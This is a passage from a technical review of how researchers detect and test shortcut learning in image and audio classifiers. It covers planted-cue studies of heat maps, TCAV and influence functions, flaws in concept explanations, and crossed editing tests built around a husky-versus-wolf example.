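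Amjad and colleagues also treat labels that appear together in COCO as evidence of misleading associations. People are present in 91% of the images with a backpack, so a model could use a person as a cue for a backpack, but it may still recognise the backpack by its straps. One way to check is to see whether the model finds backpacks on empty benches and wrongly reports them on people who carry none. Co-occurrence also doesn't reliably predict which categories a model confuses. About 80% of motorcycle images include a person and 39% a car, but the good ResNet50 confused motorcycles most with trucks and handbags.

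Their most worrying example comes from OSDaR23, a dataset for driverless trains. A ResNet50 reached 95.9% accuracy on its colour images, but CRP's pictures for "person" mostly showed platforms and staircases, which people in the dataset usually stand near. Among the dataset's labels, the concepts for "person" were least distinct from those for "track". Amjad and colleagues infer that the model would generalise poorly. If it does use platforms to detect people, it could miss someone on an open stretch of line, where detection matters most. The maps justify testing this hypothesis urgently, but the high accuracy neither supports nor refutes it, because the test images come from the same dataset. A test would need photographs of people on the line far from any station, and of empty platforms.

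## How often do explanations point to the wrong cause?

An explanation can miss a shortcut that the model uses, or highlight a cue that it doesn't use. Researchers can't count these errors on an ordinary classifier because they don't know for certain which cues it uses. They therefore plant a cue in the training images, check that the model relies on it, and see whether the explanations reveal it. The results depend heavily on whether the reader already suspects the cue, so no single error rate covers every case.

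### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of arthritic knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blur over the background) to the training images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image from the "pre-puberty" class.

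They confirmed that a model relied on the cue by adding it to images that the model had placed in some other class. If $j$ is the class that had the cue in training, then

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{prediction with the cue} = j \;\mid\; \text{prediction without the cue} \ne j)$$

If a model assigns 160 clean X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 144 of them into pre-puberty, its score is 144/160, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A wolf classifier that changes 40% of its answers when snow appears would fall into neither group, so the results below describe extreme cases.

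The team tested four kinds of heat map, the concept method TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given test image. Three measures compare the resulting explanations:

| Measure | Explanations compared | Score of a good method |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The shortcut model's explanation of an image with the cue, and an ideal one that marks only the cue | High |
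| Cause for concern | The shortcut model's and the sound model's explanations of images without the cue | Low |
| False alarm | The shortcut model's and the sound model's explanations of images with the cue | Low |

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the sound model's explanation with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. For heat maps, all these measures use a standard index of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

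### When the reader knows the cue

Heat maps of the shortcut models did highlight the tag. But so did heat maps of the sound models, which ignored it. The table gives the similarity of each map to an ideal map of the tag alone:

| Heat map | Hands: shortcut model | Hands: sound model | Knees: shortcut model | Knees: sound model | Dogs: shortcut model | Dogs: sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
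| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the two kinds of model differ by 0.07 at most, and the plain gradient map highlights the tag slightly more in the sound model. The tag's sharp edges and strong contrast may cause these maps to highlight it whatever features the model uses. Someone who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted would therefore learn very little without a map from a sound model for comparison.

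The blur produced the opposite error, as the maps largely failed to show a known cue that the models relied on heavily. Similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and dataset. This is worrying for confused pairs because the suspected cue is often a property of the whole background.

TCAV did better on false alarms. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores separated shortcut models from sound ones and showed no reliance on either cue in the sound models. But TCAV, too, failed on the blur. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top for a shortcut model, but only when the test image also had a tag. A common quality check for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, also improved in the shortcut models, so an engineer who used it would have trusted the faulty model more.

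### When the reader does not know the cue

An engineer who hasn't thought of the tag will probably look at explanations of ordinary images and test ordinary concepts. For the hand X-rays, these were six regions that radiologists examine, such as the wrist. The statistical test found no difference between the TCAV scores of shortcut and sound models on these regions. With so few concepts, the test could have missed a small difference, but the scores would not have led anyone to the tag.

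The heat maps are harder to interpret. On images without the tag, three of the four methods produced maps with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 between shortcut and sound models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the unknown cue, but these scores are weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. The measure has no built-in baseline, and maps from two sound models trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much. An engineer with only one model also has no second map to compare.

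Automatic concept discovery would not have solved this problem. ACE, the method that found the jerseys in the basketball photographs, cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The team then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about misleading cues and others did not. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk for conditions that the researchers report as statistically significant:

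| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Without the warning, the explanations still lowered its median rating from 4 to a neutral 3. Participants given SmoothGrad or TCAV still gave the sound model a median of 4, so they had noticed some sign of trouble with the shortcut model. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests general distrust.

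### Do explanations contain evidence that people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the three measures because heat maps, concepts and influence functions each need a different similarity index, so their scores aren't comparable. The scores are also hard to interpret. On small pictures of hearts and ovals, an ideal heat map scored 1.000 for known-signal detection and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. The problem may be milder on photographs, since Adebayo and colleagues found similarities below 0.005 between natural images. Still, the example shows that a high score means little without a useless explanation's score for comparison.

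Cardozo and colleagues replace the human reader with a second classifier. It receives an explanation and has to decide whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on models it has not seen before, so 50% means that it found nothing useful. In theory, if the second classifier is good enough, its average error in bits is about

$$1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if shortcut and sound models produce the same range of explanations and 1 if the two ranges never overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely that good, so the team used accuracy.

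For each planted cue (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), the researchers trained 100 shortcut models and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The second figure in each cell is for the hardest images, which came from classes unconnected with the cue and did not contain it.

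| Shapes and cue | Heat maps: all images / hardest | Influential training images: all / hardest | Concepts: all / hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 80% / 59% | 89% / 86% | 72% / 58% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83% / 69% | 88% / 83% | 71% / 60% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 72% / 61% | 80% / 71% | 74% / 65% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% / 100% | 68% / 62% | 60% / 56% |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 100% / 100% | 87% / 84% | 72% / 64% |
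| 3D shapes, noise | 99% / 98% | 70% / 65% | 57% / 57% |

For the 3D shapes, the second classifier could identify a shortcut model almost perfectly from a heat map of an unrelated, unaltered picture, even though a person would see nothing wrong with the heat map. Explanations can therefore contain traces of a shortcut that people don't notice.

This result is compatible with the user study, because the second classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted, all involving the same cue. An engineer who suspects one model has no such collection and would have to guess the cue to build one. The experiment also trained a separate classifier for each cue, so it does not show whether a classifier trained on stripes would recognise reliance on a blur. The ranking of the methods also reverses. Concepts usually gave the second classifier the least information but helped people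 the most, probably because people can read them.

### A test on sounds

A more recent experiment had more success identifying cues without a list of candidates. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, studied classifiers of everyday sounds. They planted shortcuts by choosing training clips in which a target sound, such as applause, occurred with a companion sound, such as laughter. They counted a shortcut as learned if the model did significantly worse on clips without the companion sound.

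To explain a model, the researchers masked short stretches of each clip to see which ones mattered, then silenced all but the most important 10%. Six audio-language models described what remained. A language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts, and the researchers kept those that at least three of the six had produced. Recall in the table is the average for target and non-target clips.

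| Target and companion | Recall with the companion | Recall without it | Concept matching the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" (5 of 6) |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

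The method clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, in birds, it gave only a vague description, which a person would have to check by listening. The dog model had not learned the clock shortcut, and the method correctly did not identify a clock.

The list for a model trained on applause without laughter is less reassuring, because it contained "crowd noise", "beep" and "explosion" as well as "applause". The researchers found crowd-related tags on 21 of the 30 clips, so "crowd noise" reflects what normally surrounds applause. Music was present in 15, and it can sound like a beep when cut abruptly. "Explosion" was a misdescription of the clapping. Bolaños and colleagues present the unexpected concepts as a strength, because they could reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. But the experiment did not test whether removing the crowd changes the prediction, and a crowd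 is arguably part of applause. The study's success measure checks only whether the expected concept is on the list, so extra concepts do not lower the score. An engineer who treated every unexpected concept as a shortcut would have raised several false alarms.

### The pictures that define a concept

Concept explanations can also go wrong because of the labelled photographs used to define the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two photograph collections. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, but plaything and road with the second. The second collection also made "dog" important for cornfields. Of 123 units inside the network, 60 received very different names from the two collections, including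 one named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

They also learned TCAV's concept vectors from each collection. Across 32 concepts, the two versions of each vector had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they usually pointed in very different directions. Yet each version detected its concept fairly well in the collection it was learned from. Several directions can evidently separate pictures with a dog from pictures without one, depending on what else the pictures contain.

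This fault can produce either error for a confused pair. A "snow" vector learned from photographs of wolves may respond partly to fur and muzzles, which would make features of the animals look like a shortcut. One learned from photographs of ski resorts may respond to bright jackets and miss the snow behind a husky. Researchers can check for this by redefining the concept with new pictures and seeing whether its effect on the margin keeps the same sign and roughly the same size. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend pictures similar to the model's training data, but those may repeat the suspected pairing of animal and background. Snow scenes that show neither animal, or both equally often, avoid this problem.

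Some concepts are also harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network recognises toilets at least as easily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well concepts and classes were recognised, using a score where 100% is perfect. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For bird attributes and bird species, the medians were 2.3% and 65.9%. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five leading concepts scored lower than the class itself.

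The comparison favours the classes because whole networks were trained to recognise them, while the concept detectors were simple linear ones. A low score therefore makes an explanation doubtful but does not prove that the classifier does not use the concept. When the explanation is wrong, it usually hides a shortcut. For example, a weak detector for "pale blue eyes" may respond to anything typical of husky photographs, including a harness or a garden, and the explanation will then wrongly attribute the prediction to the eyes. Testing each detector on new pictures would reveal this, and the engineer can drop any concept that is harder to recognise than the two classes.

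People also miss more concepts when they check a longer list. In a study of 125 people, participants spotted 72% of the concepts present in an image when the list had 8 entries, but only 57% when it had 32. An engineer should therefore rank concepts by their effect on the margin and check the first few carefully.

### Concepts that stand in for one another

A network can fail to distinguish concepts that usually appear together. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), studied networks trained to predict concepts such as "black bill". When they erased the bill from a photograph of a bird, the network still predicted its colour, length and shape with high confidence. Confidence in two of these concepts stayed high even after they erased the whole head.

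They then generated pictures of 3D shapes in which a ring and a faceted ball always appeared together or not at all. On new pictures where the two shapes appeared independently, the network recognised the ring with 99.5% accuracy and the ball with only 43.1%. It had learned to find the ring and used it to report both shapes. Ordinary test accuracy still did not reveal the problem at a correlation of 0.89 and with half the training data, because the test pictures had the same correlation.

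If wolves usually stand in snow, a concept labelled "muzzle" may partly detect snow, making the shortcut look like a class feature. A concept labelled "snow" can also respond to muzzles, making a shared feature look like a shortcut. In the shapes experiment, the easier concept replaced the harder one. If the same holds for photographs, mistaking the shortcut for a class feature is the more likely error, because snow is probably easier to learn than a muzzle.

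Removing the concept from the picture to see whether its score falls can catch this, as can measuring accuracy on images that contain only one of the two concepts. Both controls are worth using. For the numbers 1 and 2 on traffic signs, the accuracy test raised doubts only about "2", but removing the "1" hardly changed the score for "1", while removing the "2" changed both scores.

### Where a concept fires and what made it fire

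Engineers often name a feature by looking at where in the image it responds most strongly. In a vision transformer, every patch exchanges information with the others, so the strongest response may be far from its cause. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they named "Despair". In one image it fired most strongly on the floor in the background, but spilled pills and a frowning face together triggered it.

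The researchers inspected the first 100 features in each layer of a CLIP model. Such mismatches were rare in the early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22. These counts depend on the researchers' own judgement of which places matched.

When a feature activates on the background in response to the animal, a genuine class feature looks like a background shortcut. A real shortcut is hidden if the feature activates on the animal but responds to the snow around it. Han and colleagues traced the activation back to the patches that produced it, then tested the result by inserting patches into a blank image in order of importance. The patches found by tracing restored the feature much faster than the patches where it had activated most strongly. An engineer who suspects that a feature responds to the background can insert the animal and the background separately and see which one restores it.

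### Importance scores that do not add up

Even well-defined concepts can come with the wrong importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), use a simple test. If the scores describe the model's computation, then multiplying each concept's strength by its importance and adding up the results should reproduce the logits:

$$\hat f_k(x) = \sum_c \alpha_{k,c}\, u_c(x)$$

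Here $u_c(x)$ is the strength of concept $c$ in the image and $\alpha_{k,c}$ is its importance for class $k$. The test compares these estimates with the real logits for all classes. It also scores how well the resulting probabilities match, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

One evaluation compared seven explanation methods on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. Five of them, including CRAFT and a sparse autoencoder, reproduced the model's top class for more than 90% of images. But the probability error was 0.88 for CRAFT and 0.20 for the autoencoder, which was the best method. The correlation between the estimated and actual class rankings was 0.07 for CRAFT and 0.37 for the autoencoder. An explanation can therefore account for the winning class and still be badly wrong about its rival, which makes it unsuitable for explaining the margin between them.

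Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to methods that find separate concepts for each class, because those concepts describe images of other classes poorly. The test puts CRAFT at a disadvantage because its importance scores measure shares of variation and were never meant to add up to a logit. A poor result shows that an engineer can't add the scores to get the logit, but it doesn't show whether the concepts themselves are meaningful.

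Earlier tests had missed the problem. An explanation with random importance scores got a perfect mark on one test because the test never used those scores. On another, a completely random explanation scored 97.6% agreement with the model, while one built from the model's own weights scored 9.0%. Kumar and Ahuja also distrust tests that delete concepts, because setting a concept to zero can produce activations unlike those of any real image. The same objection applies to the mostly blank pictures in Han and colleagues' test.

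Wrong importance scores can exaggerate a shared feature. If a ball really adds 2.0 to both logits but the explanation lists 2.4 for volleyball, the ball will seem to cause the mistake. Wrong scores can also omit a shortcut. If the real margin is −0.4 but the listed concepts add up to +0.9, the missing −1.3 is more than enough to explain the error, and whatever produced it is not on the list. Comparing the sum with the real margin on each misclassified image catches both problems in the final layer, the only layer where Kumar and Ahuja's test applies. For concepts from earlier layers, the engineer has to change the image and see whether the margin moves.

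## Does the confusion change when the suspected cue is added or removed?

Huskies photographed on snow may also be in brighter light, further from the camera or in harness, and any of these differences could cause the mistake. Painting snow behind a husky that was photographed on grass keeps the dog, its pose and its distance from the camera the same. If the margin then moves towards "wolf", the edit must have caused the change. Counting errors on snowy images or finding a bright patch on a heat map can't establish that. The engineer still has to find out whether the snow or a side effect of the editing was responsible.

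### A crossed test for two classes

A crossed test uses both animals, each with and without the cue. The engineer takes photographs of wolves and huskies on grass and has an editing program repaint the grass as snow. As a control, the same program repaints the same area as different grass. Write $m_{WS}$ for the average margin (wolf minus husky) of wolves on snow, $m_{WG}$ for wolves on grass, and $m_{HS}$ and $m_{HG}$ for the huskies. Three quantities summarise the result:

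$$\text{animal effect} = \frac{m_{WS}+m_{WG}}{2} - \frac{m_{HS}+m_{HG}}{2}$$

$$\text{snow effect} = \frac{(m_{WS}-m_{WG}) + (m_{HS}-m_{HG})}{2}$$

$$\text{combination} = (m_{WS}-m_{WG}) - (m_{HS}-m_{HG})$$

The combination is zero if snow shifts the margin equally for both animals. The table gives invented results for four models, each of which classifies a husky on snow as a wolf with a margin of +0.3.

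| | Snow shortcut | Lookalike animals | Snow affects only huskies | Editing artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | +2.6 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| Wolf on grass | +0.8 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Husky on snow | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Husky on grass | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Animal effect | 2.3 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Snow effect | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Combination | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
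| Control: change from repainting grass as grass | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +1.6 |

In the first column, snow shifts the margin by 1.8 towards "wolf" whichever animal is in the picture, and the model labels the husky correctly on grass. Replacing the grass with other grass has almost no effect, so the model is using snow.

The lookalike model hardly responds to snow and classifies the husky as a wolf on both snow and grass. Its animal effect is only 0.6, so it barely separates the two species. Their shared shape could explain this, in which case covering the muzzle should barely change the margin. But a model trained on too few informative huskies would give the same four margins, and editing pictures can't distinguish the two explanations.

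In the third column, snow changes the result only for huskies. The model may treat snow as evidence for "wolf" only when the animal is hard to recognise, or the white ground may hide the husky's pale markings. Looking at the two logits separately helps distinguish these explanations, because camouflage should lower the husky logit, while a learned link between snow and wolves should raise the wolf logit.

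Without the control, the last model would look like a clear case of a snow shortcut. Any repainting moves its margin by 1.6, so the snow accounts for only 0.2 of the change.

Margins suit this test better than probabilities, which flatten out near 0% and 100%. In the first column, if these are the only two classes, snow raises the probability of "wolf" by 24 percentage points for wolves and 39 for huskies. This difference looks like a combination effect, even though snow shifts the margin equally for both animals. Counting changed predictions, as the spurious score does, loses even more information, because the wolf's predicted label doesn't change. The engineer also needs many photographs of each animal and several snow scenes, because one picture may have an unusual feature that exaggerates the effect.

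It also matters to test images from both classes. The pasted-child test used rocking chairs but no diapers. A model can also rely on a cue being absent, which *What is Missing?* (2026) describes for pictures of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions in the training data, so a model may learn to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Training it to ignore the patches in benign pictures may not remove that reliance. Malignant lesions have no patch to erase, so the engineer has to add one to test whether its absence affects the prediction.

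### The cue on its own

Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that contain a cue but not the object it usually accompanies, instead of editing images. They had identified 322 suspected cues across 233 ImageNet classes, and chose 100 of them, each from a different class. For each cue, they selected 75 photographs from OpenImages, a collection of nine million. They kept only photographs for which at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had predicted the class and two people agreed that the cue was present and the class object absent.

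Neuhaus and colleagues then tested other classifiers on these pictures, including a large ConvNeXt trained first on a bigger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one. It labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting as "quill", although none showed a quill (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). Much of this error doesn't show in their benchmark's main score, which measures how often a real photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a picture with only the cue. The score for quills was 0.93 out of 1, because the classifier usually gave real quills a higher probability than handwriting, even though it labelled most of the handwriting "quill".

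The classifier labeled all 75 ice hockey pictures with no visible puck as "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that it never learned the object, since the puck in ImageNet's photographs is often tiny or out of sight.

These rates come from pictures that at least two classifiers had already misclassified, so they don't estimate how often handwriting or hockey players mislead a model in ordinary use. In a smaller check that avoided this selection, the researchers collected ten pictures for each of three cues without consulting any model, then used them to test the network that had helped find the cues.

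| Cue without the class object | Predicted class | Pictures given that class | After suppressing the cue inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder | Hummingbird | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Buildings beside a canal | Gondola | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| US flag | Flagpole | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last column comes from a correction that removes the suspected component's positive contribution to the class's logit. The fall from seven errors to none is good evidence that the flag component was causing them. Half the errors for the feeder and the canal remained, so other parts of the network probably respond to those cues too. Thirty pictures is a small sample, though, and this network classified only 57.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, far below the best classifiers of 2022.

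A picture of the cue alone is a useful addition to the crossed test. If empty snow gives a higher margin than empty grass, snow favours "wolf" even with no animal present, which counts against camouflage as the explanation. The margin is more informative here than the predicted label, because a classifier with a fixed list must choose a class even when none fits. The standard ImageNet list has no class for bird feeders, for example, so no label fully fits a picture of an empty feeder.

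Neuhaus and colleagues also added cues to existing photographs with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Adding graffiti changed a prediction to "freight car", and adding a jet of water changed one to "fireboat". The edits were optimized to strengthen the cue, raise the classifier's confidence in the new class, and stay close to the original picture. They look convincing, but because the second goal favors any change that raises confidence, a changed prediction is weaker evidence that the cue was responsible than it would be after an edit made without using the classifier.

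### Letting the classifier guide the edit

An edit steered by the classifier is more useful when nobody has a cue in mind. *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*, by Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers $z$ and rebuilds it. The method shifts $z$ in the direction that lowers one classifier's score, usually until the score has dropped by 0.6, and rebuilds the picture. It then shows the original reconstruction and the altered one to a second classifier and compares the two responses:

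$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{change in the second classifier's score}}{\text{change in the first classifier's score}}$$

A value near 1 means both scores fell together, and a value near 0 means the second classifier didn't respond to whatever the first was using.

To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a faulty smile detector by adding 0.3 times the score of an arched-eyebrow detector to the score of an ordinary smile detector. On an example face, the relative change for eyebrows was 0.01 with the ordinary detector and 0.97 with the faulty one. The 0.97 means that the eyebrow score fell almost as far as the faulty detector's combined score. Because the combined score includes only 0.3 times the eyebrow score, eyebrows accounted for about 29% of the drop, not 97%.

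Results for unmodified face classifiers show why it is useful to alter the pictures, since correlations alone can lead an engineer to suspect the wrong pair of labels. The labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training data, and so were the classifiers' predictions for them. Yet altering a face to lower the "male" score hardly affected the "big nose" score. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the data, but their scores were strongly linked when faces were altered.

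On Waterbirds, the researchers altered pictures to lower the "waterbird" score and measured the response of a classifier for water backgrounds. The relative change was 0.35 for an ordinary bird model and 0.25 for one trained to do well on its worst combination of bird and background. The second model was also much better at telling the birds apart. The remaining 0.25 is hard to interpret because the background classifier may have learned to recognise ducks as a sign of water. It would then respond when the duck changes, and the two classifiers would seem to share a background cue. The researchers suggest using several detectors for the same concept, trained on different data.

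For huskies and wolves, the engineer could alter a picture to lower the wolf-minus-husky margin, then apply independent detectors for snow, harnesses and eye colour. A fall in the snow score would make snow a candidate for the crossed test. The search can't find cues that the autoencoder can't draw, and the autoencoder used for Waterbirds had trouble drawing the birds themselves.

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, designed a method specifically for misclassified images of similar classes, such as bird species and dog breeds. It exchanges pieces of the network's internal description and leaves the picture alone:

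1. The network processes the misclassified image and 20 correctly classified ones, up to its last convolutional layer, which describes the image as a grid of locations.
2. The method dims each location in turn and records how far the prediction falls, which estimates that location's contribution.
3. It replaces the most influential location with a similar one from the correctly classified images, chosen to raise the score of the right class.
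4. It repeats the exchange until the prediction is correct, or gives up after 100 attempts.

Comparing the grids before and after shows which locations supported the wrong class and which led to the right one. In one example, a network had misclassified a cactus wren as a roadrunner. The head supported "roadrunner", and the area around the feet was decisive in changing the label to "cactus wren".

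Zhang, Yin and Lee evaluated the maps by blurring or restoring the highlighted pixels and measuring the effect on the prediction. With a ResNet-50 on birds, restoring pixels in the map's order scored 43.0%, against 40.5% for the most similar earlier method. This shows that the maps find influential pixels, but showing that they find the cause of a mistake would require errors with a known, planted cause. Correcting the prediction by exchanging pieces is also weak evidence of the cause, because enough pieces from correctly classified wrens will eventually make the classifier label almost any image a wren. The number of exchanges is more informative, since a mistake that one exchange corrects probably has a narrower cause than one that needs 60.

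Newer systems automate more of this process. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes cues, generates pictures, edits them from written instructions and reads the classifier's scores. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) changes individual features in generated pictures and reports that models with similar accuracy can depend on quite different irrelevant features. A vision transformer relied more on broad, low-level properties of the image, and a ResNet on finer details. The results depend on the image generator and the software that divides the picture into parts, so a person still has to check the edits.

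### Removing a cue inside the network

Some deletion tests remove a cue from the network's internal numbers, and the depth at which they do so matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this by running the same classifier on an original picture and on a copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they took the numbers for the cue's location from the second run, put them into the first, and let the network finish. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

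$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the logit of the originally predicted class, $z(x')$ is that logit for the image without the cue, and $z_l$ is the logit after the exchange at layer $l$. Suppose replacing the snow in the image lowers the wolf logit by 2.0, but exchanging the snowy area's activations at a late layer lowers it by only 0.3. Then $W_l$ is 0.15, and an engineer who ran only the late test would conclude that snow hardly mattered.

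Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" once $W_l$ stays at or below 0.20 for three layers in a row. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. Of the cues that affected the prediction, 86.2% to 93.1% became locked in, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had usually spread to other locations.

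The paper's subtitle says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". Here, "removed" means that the cue was in the picture when the network began processing it, and the researchers took it out of its original location partway through. They did not find that a classifier detects snow in a photograph that never had any. Some lock-in also follows from the design, because a vision transformer of this kind usually makes its prediction from a separate summary token, which Wang and Lu never replaced. Exchanging the image's own tokens after the last layer therefore can't change the prediction.

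The result therefore supports editing the photograph itself. It also explains why a small effect from deleting internal features late in the network is poor evidence that a cue is harmless. The exchanges in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* happen at the end of the convolutional layers, where a location labelled "feet" may contain information from the rest of the picture.

### Edits that change more than the cue

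Removing a cue is a fair test only if its replacement is neutral, and a blacked-out region seldom is. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes brain scans in which hiding unimportant areas made a model more likely to predict "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* explains that a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so the removed region has to be filled, and a black, noisy or blurred patch becomes a cue itself. A vision transformer can instead drop the pieces of the image that contain the cue, such as snow, which avoids the patch but still removes context.

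Realistic repainting also leaves traces. Many editing programs compress and rebuild the whole picture, which slightly alters even the parts meant to stay the same. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) showed this with detectors of AI-edited images. When the edit covered at most 5% of the picture, the detectors were almost always right. When the original pixels were put back everywhere outside the edited area, the detectors did no better than guessing, a drop of 44 percentage points. Those networks were trained to detect such traces, and an animal classifier may well ignore them. But restoring the untouched pixels takes little work, and the grass-for-grass control measures any traces that remain.

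Wang and Lu's checks on their edited pictures are worth copying. Where a dataset stored the object and background separately, they changed only the background layer and allowed an average difference of at most 1/255 of the brightness range elsewhere. They used a separate vision model to compare the object before and after editing, and inspected 100 pairs for each dataset and editing method, looking for halos, missing parts and cues that were still visible. If more than 5% failed, they revised the procedure and started again. They finalized the edits before measuring what happened inside the network, so they couldn't choose the pictures that gave the neatest results.

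An edit can also change a second property that matters. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that alters one attribute of a chest X-ray, and uses its images to detect shortcuts in a medical classifier. The researchers tested whether the generator returned the same image when asked for no change, whether reversing a change restored the original, and whether separate classifiers found the requested attribute changed and the others intact. When the generator changed the direction from which the X-ray was taken, those classifiers recognised the new direction in 99.6% of the images, but gave the original answer about fluid around the lungs in only 72.6%. Some of that shortfall may be the classifiers' own mistakes, but a check of the direction alone would have missed it.

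Small, scattered changes to an image can also mislead this test, because almost invisible noise can alter a classifier's prediction without changing anything a person would call a cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) recommends visible changes that affect one concept at a time. Isolating one concept isn't always possible. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) found that evidence for a shortcut and evidence for the task can occupy the same part of an image, so deleting one may delete the other. For example, replacing the snow around a husky's legs can blur the outline of its paws.

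Backgrounds also contain useful information. In Wang and Lu's experiments, removing the cue from the input raised accuracy on the worst combination of object and cue from 75.8% to 85.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 63.8% on UrbanCars. But on pictures where the cue agreed with the class, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 98.3% to 90.7% on UrbanCars. A drop in accuracy after removing a background therefore does not prove that the edit was faulty or that a shortcut explains a particular confusion.

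### A cue the model is right to use

Suppose the engineer repaints a husky's pale blue eyes brown and the margin moves 1.5 towards "wolf". The model uses eye colour, just as it uses snow in the first column of the table, but eye colour is a real difference between the animals. The crossed test gives the same kind of result for a class feature as for a shortcut, so someone has to decide separately whether the cue belongs to the class.

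*SpurLens* (2025) turns part of that decision into four questions for a language model. Can the feature exist without the class? Is it part of the class? Do nearly all examples of the feature come with the class? Do nearly all examples of the class have the feature? A feature counts as a suspected shortcut only if the first answer is "yes" and the rest are "no". Snow meets these conditions for wolves. For a hoop or the players' jerseys in a basketball photograph, the second answer depends on whether "basketball" means the ball or the game.

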